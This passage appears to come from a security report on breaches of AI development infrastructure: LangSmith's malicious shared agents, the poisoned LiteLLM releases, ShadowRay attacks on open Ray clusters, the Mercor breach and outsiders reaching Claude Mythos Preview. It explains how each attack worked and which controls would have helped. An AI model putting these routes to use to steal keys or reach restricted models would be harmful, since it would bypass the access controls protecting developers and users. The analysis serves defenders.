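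One research team then matches screenshots to clicks, another divides the recordings into tasks, and a third removes duplicates. Each may save its own version, which strict permissions on the original would not protect.

### Measures that fit, and what they cost

Filtering on the employee's computer is the strongest protection, because Meta can't expose data it never receives. The software could leave out email and chat, skip password boxes and blur parts of the screen before it sends anything. But an agent can't learn to handle email from recordings that leave email out, and researchers can't recover material that the filter removes unnecessarily. Filtering also uses the laptop's processor and battery, and Neowin reports that employees had already complained about MCI's effect on battery life.

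A company can also keep recordings in separate stores by sensitivity. Click positions and menu choices could go in one store, and screenshots and typed text in another that far fewer people can access. Someone studying how people move a mouse would need only the first. Separation works less well for imitation training, which needs the screen and the action together, so many researchers would still ask for access to the restricted store.

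Granting access by project applies least privilege to research data. Named people can read named tables until the project ends, and any table they create keeps the permissions of its most restricted source unless a reviewer approves a change. This rule addresses the mistake Bosworth described. Project-based access slows researchers down, because they have to wait for approval and can't browse the data to see whether an idea is worth trying.

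With almost no effort, researchers can add a test account with no permissions that tries to open the tables every hour and raises an alarm if it succeeds. This check could have caught the original error within an hour and quickly shown Meta that the first fix had failed.

Short retention limits how much data a mistake can expose. If Meta had deleted recordings after 14 days, the tables open on 18 June would have held at most two weeks of activity instead of up to eight. Meta would also have had to delete every processed copy, and deletion would not remove what a model had already learned. Researchers could not repeat old experiments on the same data, although a company could keep a small sample for this after people had checked it for secrets.

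Meta might have lost little by collecting less data. Bosworth said in the interview that variety matters far more for training than volume, and that MCI had gathered too many similar examples. If he is right, a smaller group of volunteers doing a wide range of tasks could have provided much of the benefit, with far fewer private conversations to protect.

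## Monitoring and research tools as a way in: LangSmith, LiteLLM and Ray

Meta's recordings leaked to its own staff through a research data store. Outsiders have found ways into similar tools at other companies. These include tracing tools and gateways, like those in the clinic example, and cluster software, which spreads training jobs over many machines. An intruder who controls one of these tools can read prompts, answers and credentials without breaking TLS or attacking the model, because the tool already handles them in readable form.

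The tools are also often less well protected than the products they support. An engineer may set one up in an afternoon to find a bug, give it broad access so it works with everything, and skip the security review that a customer product would get. The tool may still be running years later, with far more data in it.

According to Miggo Security, LangSmith, a tracing tool made by LangChain, handles nearly 1 billion events and tens of terabytes of data every day. That averages tens of kilobytes per event, enough for several pages of text.

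### What one trace contains

Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the referral letter and check when the patient last visited. The model reads the letter and requests a search of the appointment system. The software company's program runs the search and returns the result to the model, which writes the answer. A tracing tool records each step and links the steps into one trace. Tools differ, but the trace would typically contain the following.

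| Part of the trace | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|
| Identity | The receptionist's account, the clinic and a conversation number |
| Instructions | The hidden text that the software company puts before every question |
| Prompt | The question and the full referral letter |
| Tool call | The name and date of birth used for the search |
| Tool result | The patient's appointments, perhaps with notes |
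| Answer | The summary |
| Settings | The model's name and the address that received the request |
| Measurements | The time, token count and cost of each step |
| Errors | Messages from failed steps, which may repeat the whole request |

Anyone who can read the trace can see whatever the search returned, even if the clinic restricts who can open the patient's appointment record. A trace shouldn't contain API keys, but they get in when an error message repeats a failed request or a developer passes a key to a tool as ordinary input.

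The same text also appears many times. Most models keep no memory between calls, so the program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If each exchange of question and answer has m tokens, the traces of n exchanges hold

m + 2m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, unless the tool removes duplicates. Ten exchanges of 500 tokens make a conversation of 5,000 tokens but 27,500 tokens of traces. A letter in the first message appears in all ten records, and masking it in one leaves nine readable copies.

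### LangSmith's shared agents

LangSmith has a public library, the Prompt Hub, where developers publish prompts and agents for others to use. A published agent includes settings as well as text. One setting can specify a proxy, a server that requests pass through on their way to the model. Companies have good reasons to use this setting, such as sending requests through their own gateway.

In June 2025, Noma Security disclosed that an attacker could publish an agent with this setting pointed at their own server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw, which Noma named AgentSmith, had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. If a user ran the agent with their own OpenAI key, the attacker received the key and the user's prompts. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that uploaded files and voice recordings were also exposed.

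The stranger's server could pass each request to the real model and return the real answer, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) notes that the server could also make up its own answers. TLS did not protect users because the software correctly encrypted each request for the server named in the settings, which was the stranger's. Anyone who had used the agent, even once, needed to cancel their key.

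LangChain fixed the flaw in November 2024, about seven months before Noma publicly disclosed it. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* explains that the fix took eight days and consisted of warnings. One appears when a user tries to copy an agent with a custom proxy, and another stays on the agent's page. Custom proxies still work, so the warnings protect only users who read them and know what a proxy is. A stricter fix would ignore any proxy in a public agent until the user types in its address.

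LangChain said the flaw did not affect its core platform, private agents or business customers' own installations. It said the flaw affected only users who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts", and that these were a small part of its user base, but it did not give a number. The wording is also a little unfair to those users, who could not see that the agent they chose was malicious. LangChain hosts the library, so it could have searched for agents with suspicious proxies and counted the people who ran them, although only the proxy's owner would know what it had collected.

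A similar problem returned in 2026 in the LangSmith SDK, the code library that programs use to connect to the service. According to CraftedSignal (2026), the library fetched public prompts and acted on the settings inside them without properly distinguishing a stranger's prompt from one in the user's own organisation. Corgea, another security company, warns that such a prompt could again redirect traffic meant for the model. A warning on a web page doesn't help, because a program fetches the prompt and nobody sees the page. Corgea adds that an attacker with a company's leaked LangSmith key could alter its private prompts, which the library loads without further warning.

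Miggo found a more direct threat to stored traces, which it reported on 1 December 2025. An attacker could take over the account of a logged-in LangSmith user who opened a malicious website or link, and gain access to every trace the account could open. LangChain fixed its own service by 15 December. Customers who run LangSmith on their own machines remained vulnerable until they installed a patch that LangChain released on 20 December.

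### LiteLLM's malicious releases

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads in a single month. A machine running it may hold a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Both versions looked for credentials on the machine and sent them to the attackers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a public security advisory, places the malicious code of version 1.82.7 in the LiteLLM gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also ran its code whenever Python started, so it could steal credentials even if nobody used LiteLLM.

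#### How the attackers could publish

The attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system used to check software for known flaws. They had already compromised Trivy itself. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure*, citing the security company Datadog, reports that the attackers used it to read the build machine's memory and steal a long-lived token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. In OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), Google's open-source security team also traces the LiteLLM compromise to the Trivy scan.

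The attackers seem to have used the token to upload their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's usual release process on GitHub, according to Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026). If so, a user who read the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. PyPI checked the uploader's token, which was valid.

AI Productivity's *LiteLLM PyPI Packages Hijacked with Credential-Stealing Malware* reports that LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it would have picked up a malicious release automatically. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Trivy played a role.

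#### How users found out

Users found out about the theft quickly because the attackers made a mistake. Version 1.82.8 kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at the research company FutureSearch, whose staff investigated. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes reporting the release to PyPI and later finding that 1.82.7 was malicious too.

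Someone using the project owner's account then closed the public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the owner's accounts.

Accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, says the first appeared at 10:39 UTC and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. Integrity360, a security company, says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, which would be about three hours after the first appeared. It also says FutureSearch discovered them at 11:48, about half an hour after PyPI had blocked them by LiteLLM's account, so the two timelines can't both be right. LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal but had an interest in reporting a short period,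 while Integrity360 compiled its timeline from outside.

LiteLLM gets 95 million downloads a month, or about 2,200 a minute. At that rate, there would be about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 390,000 in three hours. The number of affected machines was probably much smaller, because many downloads are of older versions and automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly. A company that wants to know whether it was affected should check which version it installed, since the exact time is in doubt.

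Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, were not affected by the malicious PyPI releases. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a copy of LiteLLM's statement published by the Turkish university METU, explains that the image used fixed versions of its components and so did not take in those releases.

LiteLLM paused new releases while it investigated. Its *Security Update* (2026) lists checksums of the versions it had audited, so users could check that their copies matched. On 30 March it released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt system with a more isolated release step. Affected companies had to replace every password and key on the compromised machines, because deleting a malicious version does not recover the credentials it has already sent. The attack reached companies including Mercor, a contractor that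 produces training data for AI developers.

### Ray's open dashboard

The company Anyscale develops Ray, open-source software that divides a large computing job, such as training a model, among a cluster of machines. Developers follow their jobs on a web dashboard and submit new ones through a connected service. For years, neither required a password, so anyone who could reach them over a network could run any program on the cluster.

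This is more serious than an open log database because a program on the cluster can usually read the training data, the models, users' requests to those models, and the credentials that jobs use to reach other systems.

#### The campaigns of 2024 and 2025

Oligo Security revealed the first known attacks in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. The attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Many of the machines kept a history of typed commands, which can contain passwords. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the sectors affected. VentureBeat wrote of thousands of companies, whereas Oligo reported hundreds of exposed companies and thousands of servers.

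In November 2025, Oligo found a second campaign by a different group, which may have been active since September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that this group mainly used other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency. It limited itself to about 60% of a cluster's capacity and hid its use of graphics processors from Ray. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% graphics processor use while the mining program occupied almost 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

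The group also stole login details that gave full control of a company's production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz found many cloud credentials on other compromised machines, and one server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They say the attackers could have taken models and user data, but not that they did. They also say the archive would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because the files would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 4,000.

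The attackers distributed their software through GitLab, a site for sharing code, until it removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The count therefore measures how many Ray servers strangers can reach, but it is weak evidence of how many they have broken into. Oligo sells software that protects against such attacks.

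#### A flaw or a misuse

Ray's maintainers have always disputed that the open dashboard is a flaw. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, and Ray's *Security* page tells them to keep clusters on an isolated network. The maintainers argue that protection has to come from outside Ray because Ray does not separate one job from another, so even with a password, any developer on a cluster could read everything there. On this view, the companies that were attacked had put an internal tool on the public internet against clear advice.

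Critics reply that many users never read the advice. Lumelsky and Elbaz add that the dispute itself causes harm. Companies usually deal with a known flaw by installing a corrected version, but the maintainers did not consider this a flaw, so they released none. VentureBeat reports that security scans also missed the flaw.

In November 2025, Ray 2.52.0 introduced optional token authentication, which requires every user and machine to present a shared secret. Anyscale's Emre Saglam acknowledged that open-source Ray had not previously enforced any authentication. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described the feature as "opt-out", but it was off unless an administrator turned it on. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated this default 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

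The organisation that manages the international register of software flaws later withdrew VulnCheck's entry. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records two reasons: the entry conflicted with the existing one for Ray, and it did not describe a valid flaw under the vendor's own security model. The second reason means that Ray worked as its makers intended, which does not answer the critics' objection to the design itself.

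Another flaw weakens the maintainers' argument about trusted networks. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the same laptop. Network isolation would not necessarily have helped, because the browser was already inside the network. The maintainers accepted this one as a flaw and fixed it in version 2.52.0. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws and gave US civilian agencies three days to act. Saglam writes that the token would have stopped this kind of attack.

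The maintainers are right that a password can't replace an isolated network. But the two campaigns show how often people leave Ray open by accident, and the maintainers now agree that authentication should be on by default.

#### The defaults now

From version 2.59, Ray turns on token authentication when a script starts a new cluster on a single machine. If an administrator starts a cluster's main machine by hand and has not created a token, Ray starts without authentication and only logs a warning. According to Ray's development documentation, from version 2.61 Ray refuses to start any cluster without a token unless the administrator explicitly turns authentication off. Existing clusters get these defaults only when their owners upgrade.

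All users of a Ray cluster share the same token, which never expires. Ray stores it in plain text and, without TLS, also sends it across the network in plain text. Companies that run Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, have better options. Anyscale has added network restrictions, mutual TLS and role-based access to its Kubernetes software, and Red Hat applies network restrictions by default on its AI platform.

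### Which controls would have helped

No single control would have stopped all three. The table gives an assessment of six.

| Control | LangSmith's shared agents | LiteLLM's malicious releases | Ray's open clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication by default | No | No | Yes |
| Pinned software versions | No | Yes | No |
| Short-lived credentials | Less use of stolen keys | Yes, with a separate release step | Less use of stolen credentials |
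| Restricted outgoing connections | Only on the company's own network | Yes, against the theft of credentials | Partly |
| Redaction before storage | No | No | No |
| Logging of who reads traces | No | No | No |

**Pinning** means installing one exact version of a program rather than the newest. A careful company also records that version's hash, so that its systems reject a different file with the same version number. Even a rule to wait three days before installing any new release would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI deleted them the same day. But pinning also preserves old flaws, so someone has to review the pinned versions regularly and update them. Saglam advises Ray users to look for pinned copies older than 2.52.0, which may still be running in forgotten test systems.

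A short-lived publishing token would have been much less useful to an attacker. PyPI can give a build system a token that expires within minutes, so a stolen copy would soon stop working. But a malicious scanner could request a new token if it ran in the same step as the release, so the scanner should run in a separate step that has no permission to publish. With LangSmith, a short-lived key would have limited the damage after a user stopped running the malicious agent, but the proxy would have received every new key while the agent was still in use.

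Restricting outgoing connections suits gateways well because a gateway needs to reach only a few AI providers and perhaps a tracing tool. On a machine with a list of permitted destinations, the malicious version of LiteLLM could have collected credentials but not sent them to the attackers. A research cluster is harder to restrict. The attackers on Ray downloaded software from GitHub, which many researchers need, and sent their mining traffic through the port used for encrypted web pages. Blocking unusual ports would have stopped neither, although a list of permitted destinations would have cut off the mining. If a LangSmith agent ran on LangChain's servers, only LangChain could have restricted its connections.

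Redaction would have made little difference in these three cases, because the attackers took live requests and credentials. It matters when someone gets into the trace store itself, as with the account flaw that Miggo found or DeepSeek's open log database. The application should replace names and numbers before it sends a trace, so that the tracing company never receives them. A simple replacement such as "[name]" makes it hard to follow one patient through several steps. The application can instead calculate a code from the name and a secret key K:

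code = HMAC(K, name)

The same patient always has the same code. A hash without a key would be unsafe, because anyone could hash a list of likely names and compare the results. Anyone with K could do the same, so K has to stay outside the tracing tool. Developers lose some information, and would struggle to find, for example, a bug that appears only when a surname contains an apostrophe. A company can keep a few full traces for such cases and delete them after several days.

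If an intruder took over a developer's LangSmith account, a complete log of who reads the traces would show which clinics' conversations the account had opened or exported, so the software company could warn only those clinics. Without that log, it would have to warn every clinic. On a Ray cluster where twenty people share a token, a log can show only that someone with the token submitted a job.

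## A breached training-data contractor: Mercor and access to Claude Mythos

Mercor, one of the companies affected by the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026, produces training data for several competing AI developers. A single intrusion at such a company can expose confidential work for all of them, along with the identity documents of the workers who produced it. In April, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had used information from the Mercor breach to help gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations.

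### What a training-data contractor makes

According to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists for AI developers that need expert judgement to train their models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor pays experts up to $200 an hour to fill out forms and write reports. Its co-founder and chief executive, Brendan Foody, said developers need these experts because companies such as banks don't want to hand over data that would help automate their own business. The developers instead hire those companies' former employees.

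Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at reviewing leases. A property lawyer working through Mercor writes a realistic task and a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain, with points for each. She might give 5 points for noticing that the tenant can't leave before the third year, 3 for spotting a missing repair clause and 2 for a clear explanation. A person or another model then grades each answer:

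score = sum of (w_i × c_i) / sum of w_i

Here w_i is the number of points for item i, and c_i is 1 if the answer contains the item and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that misses only the repair clause scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The lawyer may also read two answers and mark the better one, which is called a preference annotation.

A competitor would learn very little from one lease rubric, but several thousand rubrics would show which professions a developer wants its model to work in, what the developer counts as a good answer and how it checks its graders. They would probably also show where its current model is weak, since developers have little reason to pay experts for tasks the model already does well. A competitor could also train its own model on the tasks. If the files include tests, the developer can no longer trust the results, because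 other companies may have trained their models on the questions.

The work is expensive to repeat. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* estimates that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

Mercor also interviews candidate experts on video, checks their identity documents and collects their payment details. These files reveal nothing about a developer's methods, but a leak can do more lasting harm to the people in them, who can't replace their faces the way a developer can replace its rubrics.

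### The breach of March 2026

The intrusion happened on or about 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, according to a complaint summarised by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld in *Mercor Data Breach*. On 30 March the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter writes that the asking price for a non-exclusive copy was allegedly $1 million, less than Mercor's contractors collectively earn in a day.

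Lapsus$ posted samples. Mint, citing TechCrunch, reports that the samples included material from the workplace chat program Slack, data from a ticketing system, and two videos that supposedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of the thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and said it had hired outside forensic investigators. Its spokesperson would not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data.

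Accounts differ on who broke into Mercor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP, and says Lapsus$ deliberately targeted Mercor through it. According to the complaint that Hausfeld summarises, TeamPCP also claimed responsibility for the Mercor intrusion. One group may have stolen Mercor's credentials and the other used them, but that is a guess.

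The figure of 4 terabytes also comes from the attackers. The complaint, which relies on public reports, divides it into about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data. These add up to 4.15 terabytes, 72% of which is video and identity documents. The total is a poor measure of how much of the developers' work was stolen, because an hour of video can take up a gigabyte, while a rubric takes up a few kilobytes. Every rubric Mercor ever made might fit in a small fraction of the total.

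The most specific claim about the developers' files comes from ajing (2026), a blogger who worked from public reports. The blogger writes that the stolen data included 84 workspaces from Airtable, an online database service, with training data, rubrics and preference annotations made for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. This is unverified, and Kannegieter, writing a week after the breach, said it was unclear how much of this kind of material had leaked.

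Meta paused all its work with Mercor within days. WIRED reported that the pause was indefinite and that other developers were reconsidering their contracts. Meta later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) reports that Meta had not resumed work by 22 July. The pause stopped Meta from sending Mercor anything new, but it could not recover files that Mercor already had.

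Mercor's business grew despite the breach. Most of its customers evidently needed its data enough to accept the risk of another leak. 茄子, citing a financial document obtained by The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models. In July Mercor was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025.

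### Lawsuits and what Mercor has confirmed

Contractors and others filed at least seven class actions within about two weeks in April. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports claims that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a complaint in which the plaintiffs estimate that more than 40,000 people in the US were affected. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* reports that Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, so the plaintiffs' estimate is plausible if it includes people from other years.

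Some of the suits also allege that, before the breach, Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and used recorded interviews to train AI models. One suit alleges that it broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. The plaintiffs also say Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, an obvious risk when a business hires people for what they learned in earlier jobs. Mercor called the claims speculative, "strongly" disputed them and said it complied with the law.

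Mercor has since gone beyond its first statement, saying in a notice on its website that the March attack had compromised sensitive personal data, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Statements by the companies involved support the LiteLLM link, the exposure of personal data and Meta's pause, while the figures of 4 terabytes and 84 workspaces and the number of victims are claims by the attackers, a blogger and people suing Mercor.

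### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The model is also good at exploiting flaws, which is reportedly why Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and non-profit organisations.

Tom's Hardware, summarising Bloomberg, reports that a group gained access to Claude Mythos through a worker at one of Anthropic's outside contractors, who already had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's services. The group guessed where the model was online, using knowledge from the Mercor breach of how Anthropic organised its files and named earlier models. The worker used the guess and the existing access to reach the model, then let colleagues use it too.

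Tom's Hardware does not name the worker's employer, which may have had nothing to do with Mercor. It also describes the incident as the last in a chain of breaches, from LiteLLM to Mercor to Anthropic, which makes Mercor's part sound larger than the account supports. The worker's access got the group into Anthropic's systems, and the Mercor data only helped them work out where to look once inside. A contractor who used Anthropic's services every day might have learned the naming pattern without the Mercor data.

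The group reportedly avoided questions about cybersecurity and asked the model for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Their harmless requests are therefore weak evidence that they meant no harm. Their access depended on Anthropic's servers, which makes it much less serious than stealing the model itself, because someone with a copy could run it on their own machines and Anthropic could not switch it off. Tom's Hardware adds that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. This would not be surprising, since a guess that works for one model may work for others with similar names.

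### Why a hard-to-guess address is not access control

An address identifies what a person wants from a server, and access control determines whether they may have it. This involves authentication, which checks who is asking, usually with a password or key, and authorisation, which checks whether that person has permission to use the particular thing they asked for.

By Bloomberg's account, the worker was a real contractor with a valid login, so authentication worked. The request should have failed at authorisation, where the server checks whether the worker has permission to use Mythos and refuses if not, even if the address is correct. If the account is right, this check was either missing or too permissive. For example, a rule might have let every approved contractor use every model in the same environment.

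The difficulty of guessing an address depends on how many addresses are plausible. If there are N equally likely ones, the guesser faces

H = log2(N)

bits of uncertainty. A random 128-bit address has 2^128 possibilities, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Names that people choose are far more predictable. With 20 likely product names, 10 ways of writing the version and 5 common endings, there are 1,000 possibilities, or about 10 bits. Someone who has seen the names of earlier models might reduce these to 10 candidates, or 3.3 bits. The Mercor files did not have to contain the address of Mythos to be useful. They only had to make N smaller.

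Long random addresses would not be access control either. They turn up in browser histories, server logs, emails and screenshots. As with Microsoft's storage link, anyone who finds one can use it, and the company can't shut out one person without changing the address for everybody. Hiding an address keeps automated scanners away, so it is worth doing as long as the server still checks each request.

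### The dispute over Chinese clients

Developers also worry about what contractors do with their work even without a breach. Куликова, citing Forbes, reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor in early December 2026 for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients, said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

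Other reporting supports the part he confirmed. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, citing two people who know about the plan, reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more clients there, including Chinese AI developers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk puts the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at about 2% in the second quarter of 2026. This is higher than the chief executive's figure, but the two may cover different periods. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, so even 1% would be $20 million a year.

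The fact that Mercor has Chinese clients does not show that it sold them work it had done for OpenAI or Anthropic. It could make new data for each client, as a law firm writes new contracts. Reselling a developer's rubrics would be much more serious, and helping a client copy a model would be a separate matter. Such copying is usually done by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. This requires access to the model being copied, not to a contractor's files.

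Some work is hard to classify as either new or resold. A lawyer who has spent three months writing rubrics for one developer has learned what that developer wants, and she can write similar rubrics for a competitor without copying any files.

Both accusers have a commercial interest. Like Mercor, Micro1 supplies training data from doctors, lawyers and engineers, and it was recently valued at $4.1 billion, according to Chouhan in *From selling his father's shoes on eBay at 12*. Micro1 and Mercor also compete for staff. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reported in February that Mercor had sent Micro1's employees unsolicited messages promising an "extremely aggressive offer".

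Scale AI sells to the US military as well as to AI developers. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's website, Fenkell (2026) says the company has long refused to sell data to Chinese developers and has lost revenue as a result. He wants every supplier to the US military to serve only the US and its allies and partners. This rule would cost Scale nothing extra, but Mercor would have to give up its Chinese clients to comply. The accusers' interests are a good reason to doubt claims that only they make, but Mercor itself says it has Chinese clients.

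Other American suppliers besides Mercor have such clients. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found in a joint report of 20 November that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Fenkell writes that the committees recommended that Congress examine these sales. An often-quoted estimate puts the spending of the six largest Chinese developers at about $500 million a year. The estimate is less reliable than it appears, because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the data business, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the estimate covers more than one kind of service.

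The breach could have the same effect that critics fear from Mercor's sales to Chinese clients. If the stolen files contain what the attackers claim, anyone with $1 million could buy developers' actual work, whereas those clients might get only new work of the same type.

### Limiting what contractors can reach

A developer can build a **separate environment for each vendor**, with its own accounts, keys and models. A vendor that labels medical answers from one model would have access to only that model and those answers. If Anthropic had kept Mythos out of the environment that the worker could enter, a correct guess would not have given access to it. Separate environments could also have reduced the damage at Mercor, if its experts had worked inside the developers' systems and Mercor had kept no copies. But Mercor would still have held its own interviews and identity documents, which make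 up most of the claimed 4 terabytes. Separate environments cost the developer more, because it has to run one for every vendor and give accounts to thousands of strangers.

**Access by named person and task** addresses the failed check. It applies the project-based access that would have suited Meta's recordings to models instead of tables. If Anthropic had approved the worker for Mythos, this measure would not have stopped colleagues from borrowing the login. To prevent that, Anthropic would need logins tied to one device and an alarm when several people seem to be using the same account. An alarm for dangerous questions would have missed this group because they asked for websites. Named access could not have protected files on Mercor's own systems, because Mercor decides who may read them.

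Some developers **split a project among several vendors** so that none of them sees all of it. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. With one vendor, the developer has a 5% chance of losing the whole project. With four vendors that each hold a quarter, the chance of at least one breach rises to

1 − (1 − 0.05)^4 = 18.5%

but a single breach exposes only a quarter of the work. The average loss is the same 5% of the project in both cases. Splitting therefore makes leaks more frequent and total losses much rarer, which is a good trade if the whole plan is worth more than its parts. The 18.5% assumes that breaches are independent. The LiteLLM attack hit thousands of companies at once by Mercor's account, and four vendors that all used it could have lost their quarters on the same day. Splitting also would not have kept naming patterns secret, since one vendor's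 files may be enough to reveal them.

**Contractual bans on reuse** are most relevant to the dispute over Chinese clients. A developer can forbid a vendor to show its tasks or rubrics to anyone else, demand the right to audit and set a date for deleting old files. The ban is hard to enforce because a rewritten task looks like a new one. To detect reuse, a developer can hide a few distinctive invented examples in each vendor's files. If a competitor's model later reproduces one, the developer knows which vendor's files it came from. A ban on reuse binds only the vendor, so it could not have stopped Lapsus$, though a deletion date could have left the attackers less to steal.

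A contract also can't remove a conflict of interest. When Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, OpenAI and Google said they planned to stop working with Scale, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises funds at $500M valuation*. They presumably feared that Meta would learn about their research, although Scale denied sharing confidential information. Leaving a vendor is a customer's strongest response, but a developer that leaves still needs the data and usually moves the work to another vendor, which may run the same vulnerable software.

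**Prompt removal of access** means cancelling a person's accounts when their task ends, and a vendor's accounts when it suffers a breach. Mercor hired about 82 contractors a day in 2025, and many work on short projects. Administrators can't reliably keep up with so many departures by hand, so each account should expire automatically unless someone renews it. At Anthropic, prompt removal would have stopped the worker only if the task had already ended. Otherwise, it could only have shortened the misuse after Anthropic learned of it.

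Removing accounts does not make leaked information secret again. After the Mercor breach became public, a careful developer would have assumed that outsiders knew its file structure and model names, and tested what someone with an ordinary contractor's login could open by guessing correctly.

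## Usage data sent to an analytics company: OpenAI and Mixpanel

In November 2025, an intruder at the analytics company Mixpanel copied the names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel could have produced ordinary usage statistics without either, whereas Mercor's experts could not write training tasks without knowing what the AI developers wanted.

### What analytics code sends

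Web analytics code is a small program that developers add to a site's pages and that runs in each visitor's browser. When someone opens a page or clicks a button, the code typically sends the analytics company an event like those in the clinic example. The event can also record the action and the site the visitor came from. The company can estimate the visitor's location from the network address. The site's owner uses the company's charts to see how many people reached a page, where they gave up and how many came back.

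OpenAI had this code on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their use of its API. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) explains that Mixpanel's software tracks measures such as customer retention.

A browser sends every server its type and operating system, and often the referring site, but it doesn't have the name on someone's OpenAI account. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes the exposed names as the ones users had given the company for their accounts, so OpenAI's own software probably passed them to Mixpanel. Companies often do this because staff find it easier to look up a customer by name than by number.

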